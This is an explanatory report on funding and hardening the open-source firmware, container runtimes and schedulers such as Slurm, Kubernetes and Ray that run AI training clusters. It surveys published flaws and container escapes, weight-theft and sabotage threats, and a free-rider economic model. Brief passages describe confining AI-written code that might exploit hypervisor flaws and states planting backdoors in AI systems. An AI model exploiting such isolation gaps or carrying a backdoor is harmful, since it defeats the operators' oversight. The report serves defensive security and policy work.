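# Who Should Pay for Hardened Open-Source Software in AI Training Clusters

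## What open-source software does a training cluster depend on, and what is hardening?

A training cluster consists of thousands of AI chips and their host computers, networked to train one model. Much of the software that runs it is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and change the code. Competing AI companies run the same operating-system kernel, assign work with the same few schedulers and often write their models in the same framework.

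Attackers target this software mainly to steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, or to secretly alter the data, code or weights so that the finished model misbehaves. Flaws in the software make both easier. Hardening is any work that makes software harder to attack, from fixing bugs to proving that a class of bugs is absent. It costs money, and when someone pays to harden an open-source project, every other user benefits too, including rivals. The question of who should pay arises because no single user is obliged to.

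### From power-on to a running job

When an operator connects one of the cluster's thousands of host computers to power, the baseboard management controller (BMC) usually starts first. The BMC is a small computer on the host's board through which operators control the host remotely. It has its own processor, network connection and firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control its hardware. Someone who controls the BMC can restart the host, watch its console and, on many boards, replace the host's firmware. Reinstalling the host's operating system does not remove an intruder who controls the BMC.

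The host processor then runs its own firmware, which today almost always follows some version of a standard called UEFI. This code sets up memory and devices and loads the operating system. It runs before any security tool, so malicious host firmware can change whatever loads after it. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list the BMC and UEFI as threats in their own right.

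The usual defence is a root of trust, the hardware and code that check all other code at start-up and must themselves be trusted. It checks the digital signature on the first piece of firmware, which checks the next piece, and so on up to the kernel. It can also keep a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece so that a remote machine can confirm what code the server started with. This is called attestation. An attacker who defeats the root of trust can make a tampered server appear clean.

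The AI chips, or accelerators, have firmware too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for clusters that hostile states would attack, requires accelerators to reject any firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, even when the attacker fully controls the host. The standard requires this because the chip's other protections are all implemented in its firmware, so anyone who can modify it can switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption of data entering or leaving the chip.

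The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices for every other program. On training hosts it is nearly always Linux. An attacker who controls the kernel can read any program's ordinary memory on that host, and can hide while doing so. Some operators run a hypervisor beneath the kernel to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones, each with its own kernel. A flaw in the hypervisor can let an intruder in one virtual machine reach the others.

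A container runtime is the software that starts jobs and keeps them apart on a shared machine. Containers isolate jobs much less strongly than virtual machines do, because all ordinary containers on a host share one kernel, and a single kernel flaw may be enough to let a job escape. Guo and Tomlinson warn of such escapes, in which a malicious job reaches the host or the memory of neighbouring jobs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a system that trains models in containers and keeps verifiable records of the process, but concedes that an escape could still compromise the training.

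The scheduler operates above the single host, deciding which job runs on which machines, and when. Guo and Tomlinson name two schedulers, Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, while Kubernetes comes from cloud computing and is increasingly being adopted by AI data centres. A flaw in a container runtime usually gives an attacker one machine at a time, but an attacker who controls the scheduler can gain control of every machine, because the scheduler normally starts programs across the whole cluster. The attacker could also stop a training run that has been going for weeks.

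The training job runs in a framework such as PyTorch, often with libraries like Megatron Core or DeepSpeed that spread the work over many chips. The framework must have access to the model's weights to update them, so malicious code at this level can copy or alter them without bypassing any security barrier.

### Which layers are open

Funding open code cannot harden closed code, so it matters where the border runs. It cuts through several of the layers.

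| Layer | Open-source examples | Parts that are often closed |
|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | OpenBMC | Server makers' own versions |
| Host firmware | EDK II, coreboot | Code from processor and board makers |
| Root of trust | OpenTitan, Caliptra | Many chip makers' designs |
| Kernel | Linux | Some device drivers |
| Hypervisor | KVM, Xen | Cloud companies' own systems |
| Container runtime | containerd, runc, gVisor, Kata Containers | Operators' internal changes |
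| Scheduler | Slurm, Kubernetes | In-house schedulers |
| Accelerator software | Most of AMD's ROCm; NVIDIA's Linux kernel modules | Chip firmware; much of NVIDIA's CUDA |
| Training framework | PyTorch, Megatron Core, DeepSpeed | AI labs' own training code |

The closed-source parts are mostly around the chips and in the cloud companies' isolation layers. Amazon, for instance, runs its training and inference machines on its own Nitro system, according to a company statement that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces. An outside funder has no access to code like that. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the host's processor, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to enforce both by itself. Only NVIDIA can change this, and buyers have to ask for the change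 while the next chip is still being designed.

Operators rarely run open-source software exactly as the original project, known as the upstream project, publishes it. They usually run copies adapted by a server maker, a Linux distributor or their own engineers. An improvement made upstream protects a cluster only once it reaches the copy that the cluster runs.

### The steps of hardening

The weakest step is to fix flaws as people find them. A fix removes one known flaw from the machines whose operators install it, but gives no indication of how many flaws remain. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights from theft, uses the example of OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Over nine years, its users learned of 21 high-severity flaws. RAND also finds that attackers regularly discover such flaws years before anyone reports them. An attacker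 who found each OpenSSL flaw just two years before it was reported would have four or five usable, unreported flaws at any given time. The real number could be lower or much higher, but zero seems implausible for a state with a large staff.

An independent audit goes further by having outside specialists read the code, attack it and feed it malformed input to find flaws its developers missed. But it covers only one version of the code and lists only the flaws the specialists found. The main obstacle is the amount of code. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, notes that the codebases of leading AI labs can run to billions of lines, and wants US security agencies to develop better auditing techniques and share them with the companies. RAND instead recommends that operators of highly secure systems remove exposed code until people can review the rest thoroughly, often by hand.

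Both of these are repair, meaning hardening by finding and fixing individual flaws in existing code. Repair protects well against criminals, who mostly use flaws that are already published. Against an attacker with a private stock of unpublished flaws, defenders have to find and fix those flaws before they are used, without knowing which ones the attacker has. AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. Nevo expects attackers to gain first, since defenders have to evaluate, approve and roll out a new tool before it protects anything.

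Rewriting code in a memory-safe language removes a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found. The Linux kernel and most firmware are written largely in C, in which a small mistake can let a program write outside the memory assigned to it. Attackers have long used such mistakes to take over machines. Memory safety is a guarantee, usually provided by the programming language, against errors in the use of memory. Rust provides it for all code outside specially marked "unsafe" blocks, though low-level code needs some of these blocks to interact with hardware. A rewrite can also introduce new mistakes, and it doesn't fix errors of logic. A scheduler with no memory errors may still run a job for a user who has no right to run it. Because translation by hand is slow, the US defence research agency DARPA has a programme called TRACTOR to automate the move from C to Rust, and Nevo wants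 DARPA to build on it.

Isolation with a small trusted core assumes that large programs will always have flaws, so engineers confine them behind a barrier and concentrate on securing it. Kata Containers, an open-source runtime, works this way. In the design NVIDIA recommends for running models on hardware the model's owner does not trust, each Kubernetes job gets its own lightweight virtual machine with a stripped-down operating system, so it no longer shares the host's kernel. Confidential computing moves the barrier into the processor, so that even the host's kernel cannot read the protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this isolation, and cryptographic proof of which program is running, among the guarantees a provider of confidential AI services has to offer.

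If the isolation barrier works, it contains the damage from a flaw in a confined program. But the barrier is also software or firmware with flaws, and information can leak past it through timing or power use. A confined program also keeps the access it needs. A training framework needs access to the model's weights, so isolating a compromised framework protects other software far better than it protects the model.

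Formal verification, the strongest hardening step, produces a machine-checked proof that code meets a precise specification. The proof covers every possible input, not just those somebody tested. However, the specification may leave out something that matters. The proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware, and often about the compiler and start-up code, which an attacker can violate. Changes to the code can invalidate the proof, so someone has to keep repairing it for as long as the software develops. Code size also limits verification more than it limits other hardening steps. seL4, the best-known verified operating-system kernel, has roughly ten thousand lines of code, while Linux has tens of millions, too many for anyone to verify it in its current form any time soon.

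High assurance means strong evidence, such as a mathematical proof, that software meets its specification and does nothing else that is harmful. In practice, engineers use isolation to shrink the part that everything depends on, then verify that part. A small, unverified core is a sensible precaution but falls short of high assurance. A memory-safe rewrite falls between an unverified core and high assurance because it proves the absence of only one class of errors.

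### How strong an attacker, and what that demands of software

How far an operator needs to go up these steps depends on the attacker. RAND's study defines five security levels by the attackers a system can likely stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 covers most ordinary operations by leading state-backed groups. Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The scale is about theft of weights, and a later RAND framework extends it to the know-how behind training. Neither is mainly about sabotage.

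At the lower security levels, RAND asks mainly for repair, meaning prompt updates and sound development practice. From SL3, code that handles the weights should include as little outside code as possible, and any outside code should have a long track record. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances at the most critical points and wants those protections in hardware. At SL5, it adds formal verification of key hardware and accepts software only from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source. A project that takes contributions from strangers does not obviously meet that condition, so an operator who wants to keep such code at SL5 has to find somebody who will examine it and take responsibility for it.

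These benchmarks are based on expert judgement, and the experts RAND consulted disagreed much more about the top of the scale than the bottom. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined great power. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) informally estimated that most leading AI labs were just completing level 2 and moving into level 3. She also argued that every added piece of complexity gives attackers another opening, so SL5 would need a radically simpler training stack. She left the design of such a stack as an open research question.

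The SL5 draft of March 2026, which Thiergart and colleagues wrote for the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, divides a cluster with no connection to outside networks into two kinds of area. Systems that need direct access to protected weights, including those that do the training, sit in "Weight Enclaves", which hold only the minimum of software. Only software on the operator's approved list may run in an enclave. Every program has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it enters, and the accelerators check signatures again before they execute code. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, although many researchers work that way today.

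The rules are looser outside the enclaves so that research can move quickly. AI models may write and run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, provided the experiments stay in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges. If operators choose virtual machines, the hypervisor has to confine code written by a model that may be very good at finding flaws in the hypervisor.

A signature proves who approved a program and that nobody has changed it since, but a signed copy of Linux has the same bugs as an unsigned one. The draft calls for testing suited to a state-level attacker but does not require memory safety or formal verification of the kernel, container runtime or scheduler. Later versions may require these, since this first one covers only measures that take years to prepare. Other rules are also unsettled. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the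 most widely used security standards were not written with AI training in mind, and NIST (2026) held a workshop in July whose agenda included the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators can now build SL5 facilities with proven technology, using strict partitioning, purpose-built components with few features, and formal methods for the parts that need high assurance. But those facilities only run finished models on fixed software, while training code changes constantly, so a proof about last month's version is of limited use. If high assurance has a place in a training cluster, it is more likely in the slow-changing layers that every job passes through: the firmware, the isolation layer under the containers, and the part of the scheduler that decides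 who may run what.

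## Who maintains and pays for these components today?

Companies that use the open-source software in a training cluster, or sell hardware that needs it, employ most of its maintainers, the people who review changes and release new versions. Very little of this software fits open source's reputation for depending on volunteers who maintain, in their spare time, code that rich companies use for free.

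A non-profit foundation often hosts the project. It usually holds the project's name, sets the rules for making decisions, and uses its member companies' fees to pay for shared needs such as test machines and audits. It seldom employs the programmers, so their employers have more influence than the foundation over which work gets done. The Linux kernel is the largest example. The Linux Foundation pays Linus Torvalds, who started the kernel and still leads it, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable releases, but developers at chip makers, cloud companies and Linux distributors write most of the changes.

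| Component | Owner or host | Main employers of its developers | Main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Open Container Initiative (Linux Foundation) | Linux distributors, NTT, Docker | Go, some C |
| containerd | Cloud Native Computing Foundation (Linux Foundation) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Docker, NTT | Go |
| gVisor | Google | Google | Go |
| Kata Containers | OpenInfra Foundation (Linux Foundation) | Ant Group, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Red Hat | Rust, Go |
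| Slurm | SchedMD, now part of NVIDIA | NVIDIA | C |
| Kubernetes | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Google, Red Hat, Microsoft and many others | Go |
| Ray | PyTorch Foundation (Linux Foundation) | Anyscale | C++, Python |
| OpenBMC | Linux Foundation | IBM, Intel, Google, Meta, NVIDIA | C++ |
| EDK II | TianoCore community | Intel, Arm, Microsoft and firmware suppliers | C |
| coreboot | Software Freedom Conservancy | Google, small firmware firms; some volunteers | C |
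| Caliptra | CHIPS Alliance (Linux Foundation) | AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Hardware design code, Rust |
| OpenTitan | lowRISC | lowRISC, Google and partners | Hardware design code, C, Rust |

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the main employers of developers on any of these projects, although both train very large models on this kind of software. Google, Meta and Microsoft are, but they ran enormous data centres long before they trained large models.

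### Container runtimes

Docker, the company that made containers popular, wrote runc and containerd and later gave them to foundations. Containerd manages the containers on a host and normally calls runc, a much smaller program, to create each one. Maintainers of both projects work for several companies, so neither project would collapse if one company withdrew its staff. Still, only a handful of people maintain runc, which runs on a large share of the world's servers. In November 2025 they disclosed three serious flaws that could let a malicious container break out to its host, and released fixed versions the same day.

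Outside security work on containerd and runc has mostly involved finding and fixing flaws. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation's arm for cloud software, paid a specialist firm to test containerd with malformed input, and the German firm Cure53 audited runc.

gVisor and Kata Containers exist because their backers wanted stronger isolation than runc can give. Google wrote gVisor, which puts a second, memory-safe kernel between a container and the real one, and uses it in cloud services where customers' programs share machines. Kata Containers began in 2017 as a merger of projects from Intel and a start-up called Hyper. Cloud companies had a commercial reason to pay for both, since they sell space on the same hardware to customers who don't trust each other. An AI lab that fills a cluster with its own jobs feels that pressure less, and the extra barrier can cost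 some speed.

Containers also need a way to reach the AI chips. On NVIDIA hardware they usually do this through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, open-source code that NVIDIA's engineers maintain. In May 2025 researchers from the security company Wiz demonstrated a critical flaw in it at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin. A malicious container could use the flaw to take over its host. Wiz estimated that 37% of the cloud environments it could see contained a vulnerable copy. NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July, about two months after the demonstration.

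Two months is not especially slow for fixing a flaw of this kind, but NVIDIA had already fixed a similar escape in the toolkit in September 2024, then had to issue a second fix in February 2025 because the first was incomplete. NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the world, and the toolkit is essential to the product it sells.

### Kubernetes and Ray

Google gave Kubernetes to the CNCF in 2015, and employees of dozens of companies now work on it. The CNCF has paid for two broad audits, by Trail of Bits in 2019 and by NCC Group in 2023. The second examined version 1.24, which is now more than ten versions behind the current release.

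Even a project as well staffed as Kubernetes has neglected parts. For years, only one or two people worked on Ingress NGINX, an add-on that directs web traffic into a Kubernetes cluster, and they did so in evenings and at weekends. Wiz reported a critical flaw in it in March 2025. That November, Kubernetes's leaders announced that they would retire it because they could not find enough maintainers, though many companies relied on it. Training clusters have little need for this add-on, but its history shows that a big project's total staffing is a poor guide to how well any particular part is maintained.

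Ray is a program that spreads Python work over many machines. AI companies use it to prepare data and run some kinds of training. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created it and then founded Anyscale, which sells a managed version and still employs most of the main developers. Anyscale handed the project to the PyTorch Foundation in October 2025.

Ray has had the most visible security trouble of the three schedulers. The security firm Bishop Fox reported in 2023 that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over the network could run programs on it without logging in. Anyscale disputed that this was a flaw, because running submitted code is Ray's purpose and operators were supposed to keep it on a private network. Attackers had been exploiting this access for seven months by the time researchers made the attacks public. VentureBeat explained at the time that the dispute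 had left Ray without a patch and kept the problem from showing up in security scans.

The attacks had grown by November 2025, when Oligo Security, the firm that discovered them, described a campaign in which intruders hijacked Ray clusters to mine cryptocurrency and used each one to find more. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it first found the attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Attackers are known to have taken over far fewer servers than that. The count probably includes few frontier training clusters, because their operators have strong reasons to keep them off the open internet.

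Ray 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025, added an optional login check about two years after the original report. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, said that the check was still optional in August 2026 and that the company was working towards making it the default. The same release fixed a separate flaw, privately reported by outside researchers, that put developers' own computers at risk. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed that flaw as exploited on 17 August 2026, nearly nine months after the fix, and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

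Saglam also explained that Ray's design assumes every host and service inside the private network is, in effect, authorised to submit work. An operator who worries only about outsiders can accept this. But it leaves the rest of the cluster open to a disloyal employee, or to a state-backed group that already has a foothold on one machine, unless the operator adds controls.

### Slurm and NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD

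Slurm's developers founded a company, SchedMD, in 2010 to sell services to organisations that run the software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia acquires Slurm developer SchedMD to enhance its software capabilities* (2025). Slurm was free, and support contracts paid most of the people who maintained it. It has never had a foundation like the one that hosts Kubernetes.

On 15 December 2025 Danny Auble, SchedMD's chief executive, told users on the Slurm mailing list that the company was joining NVIDIA and that NVIDIA was committed to keeping Slurm "the open-source vendor-neutral workload manager it has always been" (SchedMD (2025)). The companies did not disclose the price.

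NVIDIA publicly promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as open-source, vendor-neutral software, to keep investing in it, and to continue offering support and training to SchedMD's hundreds of customers. It also promised to give SchedMD faster access to new systems and to keep supporting clusters that mix different makers' hardware. The announcement set no end date for these promises, gave no one outside NVIDIA a way to enforce them, and did not mention security.

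Many organizations depend on those promises. Slurm runs on more than half of the ten fastest supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking and more than half of the top hundred. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Meta, Anthropic and the French AI company Mistral use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training. OpenAI uses a different method based on Google technology. US government machines that help forecast the weather and develop nuclear weapons also run Slurm.

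Five people in the AI and supercomputing industries told Reuters they feared NVIDIA would subtly favour itself, for example by supporting its own new chips in Slurm before those of rivals such as AMD. All five had used or built systems with other companies' hardware. Addison Snell, who runs the consultancy Intersect360 Research, saw a long-run risk that a common tool would work better, or only, on NVIDIA's hardware. Other specialists were watching but not alarmed, and some users hoped NVIDIA's money would bring long-awaited updates to Slurm, which was first built for government laboratories. NVIDIA replied that Slurm is open source and that it continues to "provide enhancements for everyone".

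The worried users pointed to Bright Computing, a maker of cluster-management software that NVIDIA bought in 2022. Industry sources told Reuters that NVIDIA had since tuned the software for its own hardware, and that customers with other chips lost performance unless they did extra work. NVIDIA rejected this, saying the software supports nearly any cluster.

Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, which builds systems with NVIDIA hardware, complained about rising prices in CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator*. He said Bright's licences had typically cost hundreds of dollars a year for each machine. By late 2024, NVIDIA was selling the successor only as part of a software suite at $4,500 a year for each chip. He said support also got worse, and Nor-Tech mostly stopped using the software. Comparing the two prices overstates the increase, because the suite contains much more than cluster management and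 NVIDIA released a free version without support in May 2025. Andy Lin of Mark III Systems, another NVIDIA partner, called the SchedMD purchase a "great move" and was not troubled that NVIDIA would now own two leading schedulers, having already bought Run:ai, which works with Kubernetes.

Bright is an imperfect precedent because its software was proprietary. Slurm, as The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD* notes, is under the GPL, which lets anyone copy and change the code and requires those who distribute altered versions to share their source. NVIDIA cannot take back what SchedMD has published, but it could slow the work on rivals' hardware or charge more for support. Unhappy users could then start an independent copy, known as a fork. They would need people who know Slurm well enough to maintain it, many of whom now work for NVIDIA. Wickberg, for example, signed the 2026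 notice *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* as an NVIDIA director.

The early signs on neutrality are fairly good. In *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update*, Jacobsen (2026) told supercomputer users in April that outside contributions remained welcome and that the coming release would improve support for Slingshot, HPE's competitor to NVIDIA's InfiniBand network. A harder test, suggested by one engineer to Reuters, is how quickly Slurm supports AMD's next chips compared with NVIDIA's own products.

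SchedMD's developers plan major projects with "key customers", and most items on Jacobsen's Slurm roadmap concern speed, scale, monitoring and new hardware. A few help with security. Version 25.11 added a new way to separate jobs from one another on a host, with some of the separation left optional, and 26.05 adds an optional login for the interface that reports the cluster's activity. The team maintains Slurm competently, issuing security fixes for every supported version and supporting each major version for 18 months. But the roadmap contains no plan to move Slurm from C to another language, or to verify the part that decides who may run what.

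The purchase also complicates outside funding. Anyone who pays to harden Slurm now needs NVIDIA's staff to review and accept the changes, or must maintain them in a separate version indefinitely. AMD, or a cloud company that designs its own chips, may hesitate to pay for work on those terms.

### Firmware

OpenBMC became a Linux Foundation project in 2018, and its founding backers included Facebook, Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. These companies ran or built servers in large numbers and wanted control over code they had previously bought from suppliers. EDK II, which is used for host firmware, grew out of code that Intel released. Commercial suppliers adapt it and sell the result to server makers.

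Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found one of the most serious flaws of 2026, a memory error in an EDK II networking component. The error, rated 9.5 out of 10 for severity, could let an attacker run code before the operating system and its protections start. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026), which carries a report from Ars Technica, lists AMI, Insyde and Phoenix among the suppliers that use EDK II extensively. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of exposed servers in the millions.

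The people who found the flaw had arranged to keep it secret until January 2027 so that companies could prepare. But in September 2026, AMI posted a fix and a description of the flaw on the project's public website, where attackers could study them. The project then had to publish its official advisory in October, about a month later. Getting the fix into servers takes much longer, because each supplier and server maker has to build, test and ship its own update.

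Project Mu, the hardened version of EDK II that Microsoft maintains, also contained the vulnerable component. Memory-safe languages largely prevent this kind of flaw. Paid engineers at many companies had adapted this code, but they had inherited the component and its error.

A flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, which runs on BMCs, shows how long the last step can take. The security firm Eclypsium found that the flaw let an attacker get full control of a BMC without a password. The affected MegaRAC software is a commercial product, so it isn't direct evidence about how open code is funded, but an open-source fix has to pass through the same server makers. According to SecurityWeek, AMI's BMC software is in millions of devices, including some of NVIDIA's. Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. AMI released its fix on 11 March 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported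 that HPE and Lenovo had already passed it on, and that installing it meant taking machines out of service.

On 25 June, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Network World's *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns* reported that some companies were still waiting for complete updates from their suppliers more than three months after AMI's fix.

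Open BMC firmware has not proved clearly safer than commercial firmware. In August 2026 the security company runZero announced flaws in OpenBMC and in products from AMI, Dell, HPE, Supermicro and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* put the total at more than a dozen and reported that scans had found 86,000 BMCs reachable from the internet. The OpenBMC flaws were critical, and one let attackers bypass the login (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*). OpenBMC's backers include several of the world's largest technology companies, but an outside firm found the flaws.

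coreboot is the firmware project with the least corporate money behind it, at least for servers. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US charity, is its legal home. Google pays for much of the development because Chromebook laptops use coreboot. Support for servers depends more on small specialist firms such as 9elements in Germany and 3mdeb in Poland, which work from contract to contract. A grant from NLnet, a Dutch foundation, helped 3mdeb bring coreboot to a server board for AMD processors.

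Caliptra and OpenTitan, the two open designs for a root of trust, have been built and checked much more carefully. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra in 2022 as a block that any company can build into its own chips. They wrote its firmware in Rust, Microsoft paid NCC Group to review it in 2023, and engineers have formally verified parts of its cryptographic hardware. OpenTitan comes from Google and lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, which employs its own engineers and charges partner companies for membership.

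The difference probably has a lot to do with how expensive mistakes are to fix. A root of trust is small, and some of its code is fixed permanently when the chip is made. A company that finds an error in that code after production may have to replace the chips. With Slurm or OpenBMC it can ship an update, so its managers can put off the expensive checking.

### Where volunteers still matter

Server work on coreboot now comes closest to the common picture of open source maintained by unpaid volunteers, though small firms are paid to do much of it. Ingress NGINX fit that picture almost exactly until it was retired. Volunteers also contribute to the kernel, Kubernetes and most of the other projects, but those projects would continue without them.

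The rest have paid staff but mostly lack high assurance. As far as is publicly known, nobody has formally verified the production code of runc, containerd, gVisor, Kata Containers, Slurm, Kubernetes or Ray. University researchers have come closest with Anvil, a 2024 system they used to write and verify several new controllers, the programs that manage applications on Kubernetes, but they did not verify Kubernetes itself. gVisor and Kata Containers are written mostly in memory-safe code and provide strong isolation, which is an advance on runc, but the evidence that this isolation holds comes from testing and experience.

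Of these components, Slurm has the least assurance relative to its importance. It can start programs on every machine in a cluster, it is written in C, and one company, NVIDIA, employs its core team. NVIDIA could afford to rewrite or verify the critical parts many times over. It also maintains the Container Toolkit, helped to found Caliptra, and pays developers who work on Kata Containers and OpenBMC, so its priorities already affect security at every layer from the BMC to the scheduler.

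## Why might they be underfunded, and who ought to pay in principle?

Free riding, in which everyone waits for someone else to pay, is the usual explanation for gaps like Slurm's lack of high assurance, and it is partly right. But a few very rich companies use or sell most of what a training cluster runs on, and small groups often manage to pay for what they share. The harm that an attack does to people outside those companies may explain more of the gap.

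### A small model of free riding

Published open-source code comes close to being a public good, which is something that many people can use without using it up and that nobody can withhold from those who don't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing to its cost. Users are tempted to free ride because one more contribution will not be enough if the others pay too little, and is not needed if they pay enough.

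Suppose n operators run the same scheduler. Hardening it costs c in total and brings each operator a benefit b, such as avoided losses from attacks. The work is worth doing if the combined benefit exceeds the cost, or nb > c. But an operator that pays alone receives only its own benefit, so it will go ahead only if b > c. When c lies between b and nb, the work is worth doing but no operator has a reason to pay for it alone.

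Suppose seven operators would each gain $8 million from work that costs $30 million. Together they would gain $56 million, which is $26 million more than the cost. An operator that paid for the work alone would lose $22 million. If all seven split the cost equally, each would pay about $4.3 million and come out about $3.7 million ahead. But each would do better by dropping out while the other six paid $5 million apiece, because it would keep its whole $8 million gain.

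At most three operators can drop out. Four could pay $7.5 million each and still gain $0.5 million each, but three would have to pay $10 million each for a benefit of $8 million. Once only four remain, each knows that the project would fail if it left. Voluntary funding is therefore possible, but every operator would like to be one of the three that pay nothing. Without a binding contract, they may all wait a long time for someone else to commit.

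Now suppose one of the seven would gain $35 million, perhaps because it also sells the hardware that the scheduler runs on. It pays the $30 million alone and comes out $5 million ahead. The other six pay nothing and gain $8 million each, which is more than the payer gets. The economist Mancur Olson, who set out the general theory in 1965, called a group with such a member "privileged". In a later summary, *collective action* (2008), Olson described the outcome as an "exploitation of the great by the small" and pointed to military alliances, where the largest members tend to bear more than their share of the cost.

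A privileged group can still underfund hardening. Suppose a proof of the scheduler's access rules would cost another $20 million, and would be worth $15 million to the large operator and $3 million to each of the other six. The total benefit is $33 million, but the large operator would lose $5 million by paying alone. Unless the others make up the difference, nobody writes the proof. The scheduler is then competently maintained but lacks high assurance, which is roughly the state of Slurm under NVIDIA.

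Olson thought that small groups could often overcome this problem by bargaining, because each member notices what the others do. In a group of a million, one member's refusal to pay has no visible effect. Large groups therefore need what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Professional associations, for example, offer their members insurance and certification.

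### Do companies profit from contributing?

Open-source projects have selective incentives too. The Linux Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 500 IT leaders and reported that contributing companies get back two to five times what they put in. Two-thirds of organisations said maintainers responded faster to security issues and bug reports from contributors, and 84% of contributors said their attempts to influence a project's plans succeeded more than half the time. If these returns are real, b exceeds c for much open-source work, which would help explain why companies already employ most of the maintainers of training software.

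There is some reason to doubt the figures. The returns are respondents' own estimates, and the Linux Foundation, which is funded partly by membership fees, found one of the highest returns, 4.8 times, for joining a foundation. Companies also choose to contribute where they expect to gain most. A good average return on bug fixes and new features is weak evidence of the return on verifying a container runtime.

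An operator can also harden its own copy and keep the result private, which turns a public good back into a private one. Its engineers must then fit their changes into every new upstream version. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) reports from the same survey that the average organisation maintains 86 such private forks, each taking about 60 hours of work per release. The Linux Foundation puts the total cost at $258,000 per release cycle. That could persuade an ordinary company to send its changes upstream, but it is a trivial sum for a company that trains frontier models.

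Maintainers' limited attention can also restrict what funding achieves. Gates, Tridgell and colleagues, in *Funding Europe's Open Digital Infrastructure*, draw on Nadia Eghbal's argument that open source has two commons problems: too few users contribute, and users make so many demands that they exhaust the maintainers. Paying for more contributors eases the first problem but can worsen the second, because maintainers have to review the contributions. A funder who paid outsiders to rewrite parts of runc, which has only a handful of maintainers, would also need to pay for the maintainers' time.

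### Nevo's two reasons

The model takes b as given. Nevo, writing about AI companies' security in general, gives two reasons why companies might set b too low or hold back even when they see the benefit.

One reason AI companies may spend too little on security is that much of the harm from weak security falls on others. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in an AI system to use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. The other reason is that a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that spend less. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' own commitments as of 2025. Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

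Hardening the software also prevents harm to people who operate no cluster. If that benefit is s, the work is worth doing when nb + s > c. Suppose each of the seven operators now values the $30 million job at only $3 million, while the public would gain $40 million. The total benefit is $61 million, but the operators' share is $21 million, which is less than the job costs. They would rightly refuse to pay, even if they trusted each other completely and could sign any contract they liked. A joint industry fund can stop free riding among its members, but it cannot make them pay for benefits that go to everyone else. Somebody outside the group has to pay, or force the operators to.

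More recent evidence counts against competition as an explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that commercial rivalry can lower standards but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract this. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this.

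In the same essay, Amodei announced a bigger sacrifice. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which he says that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, not in response to an incident. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

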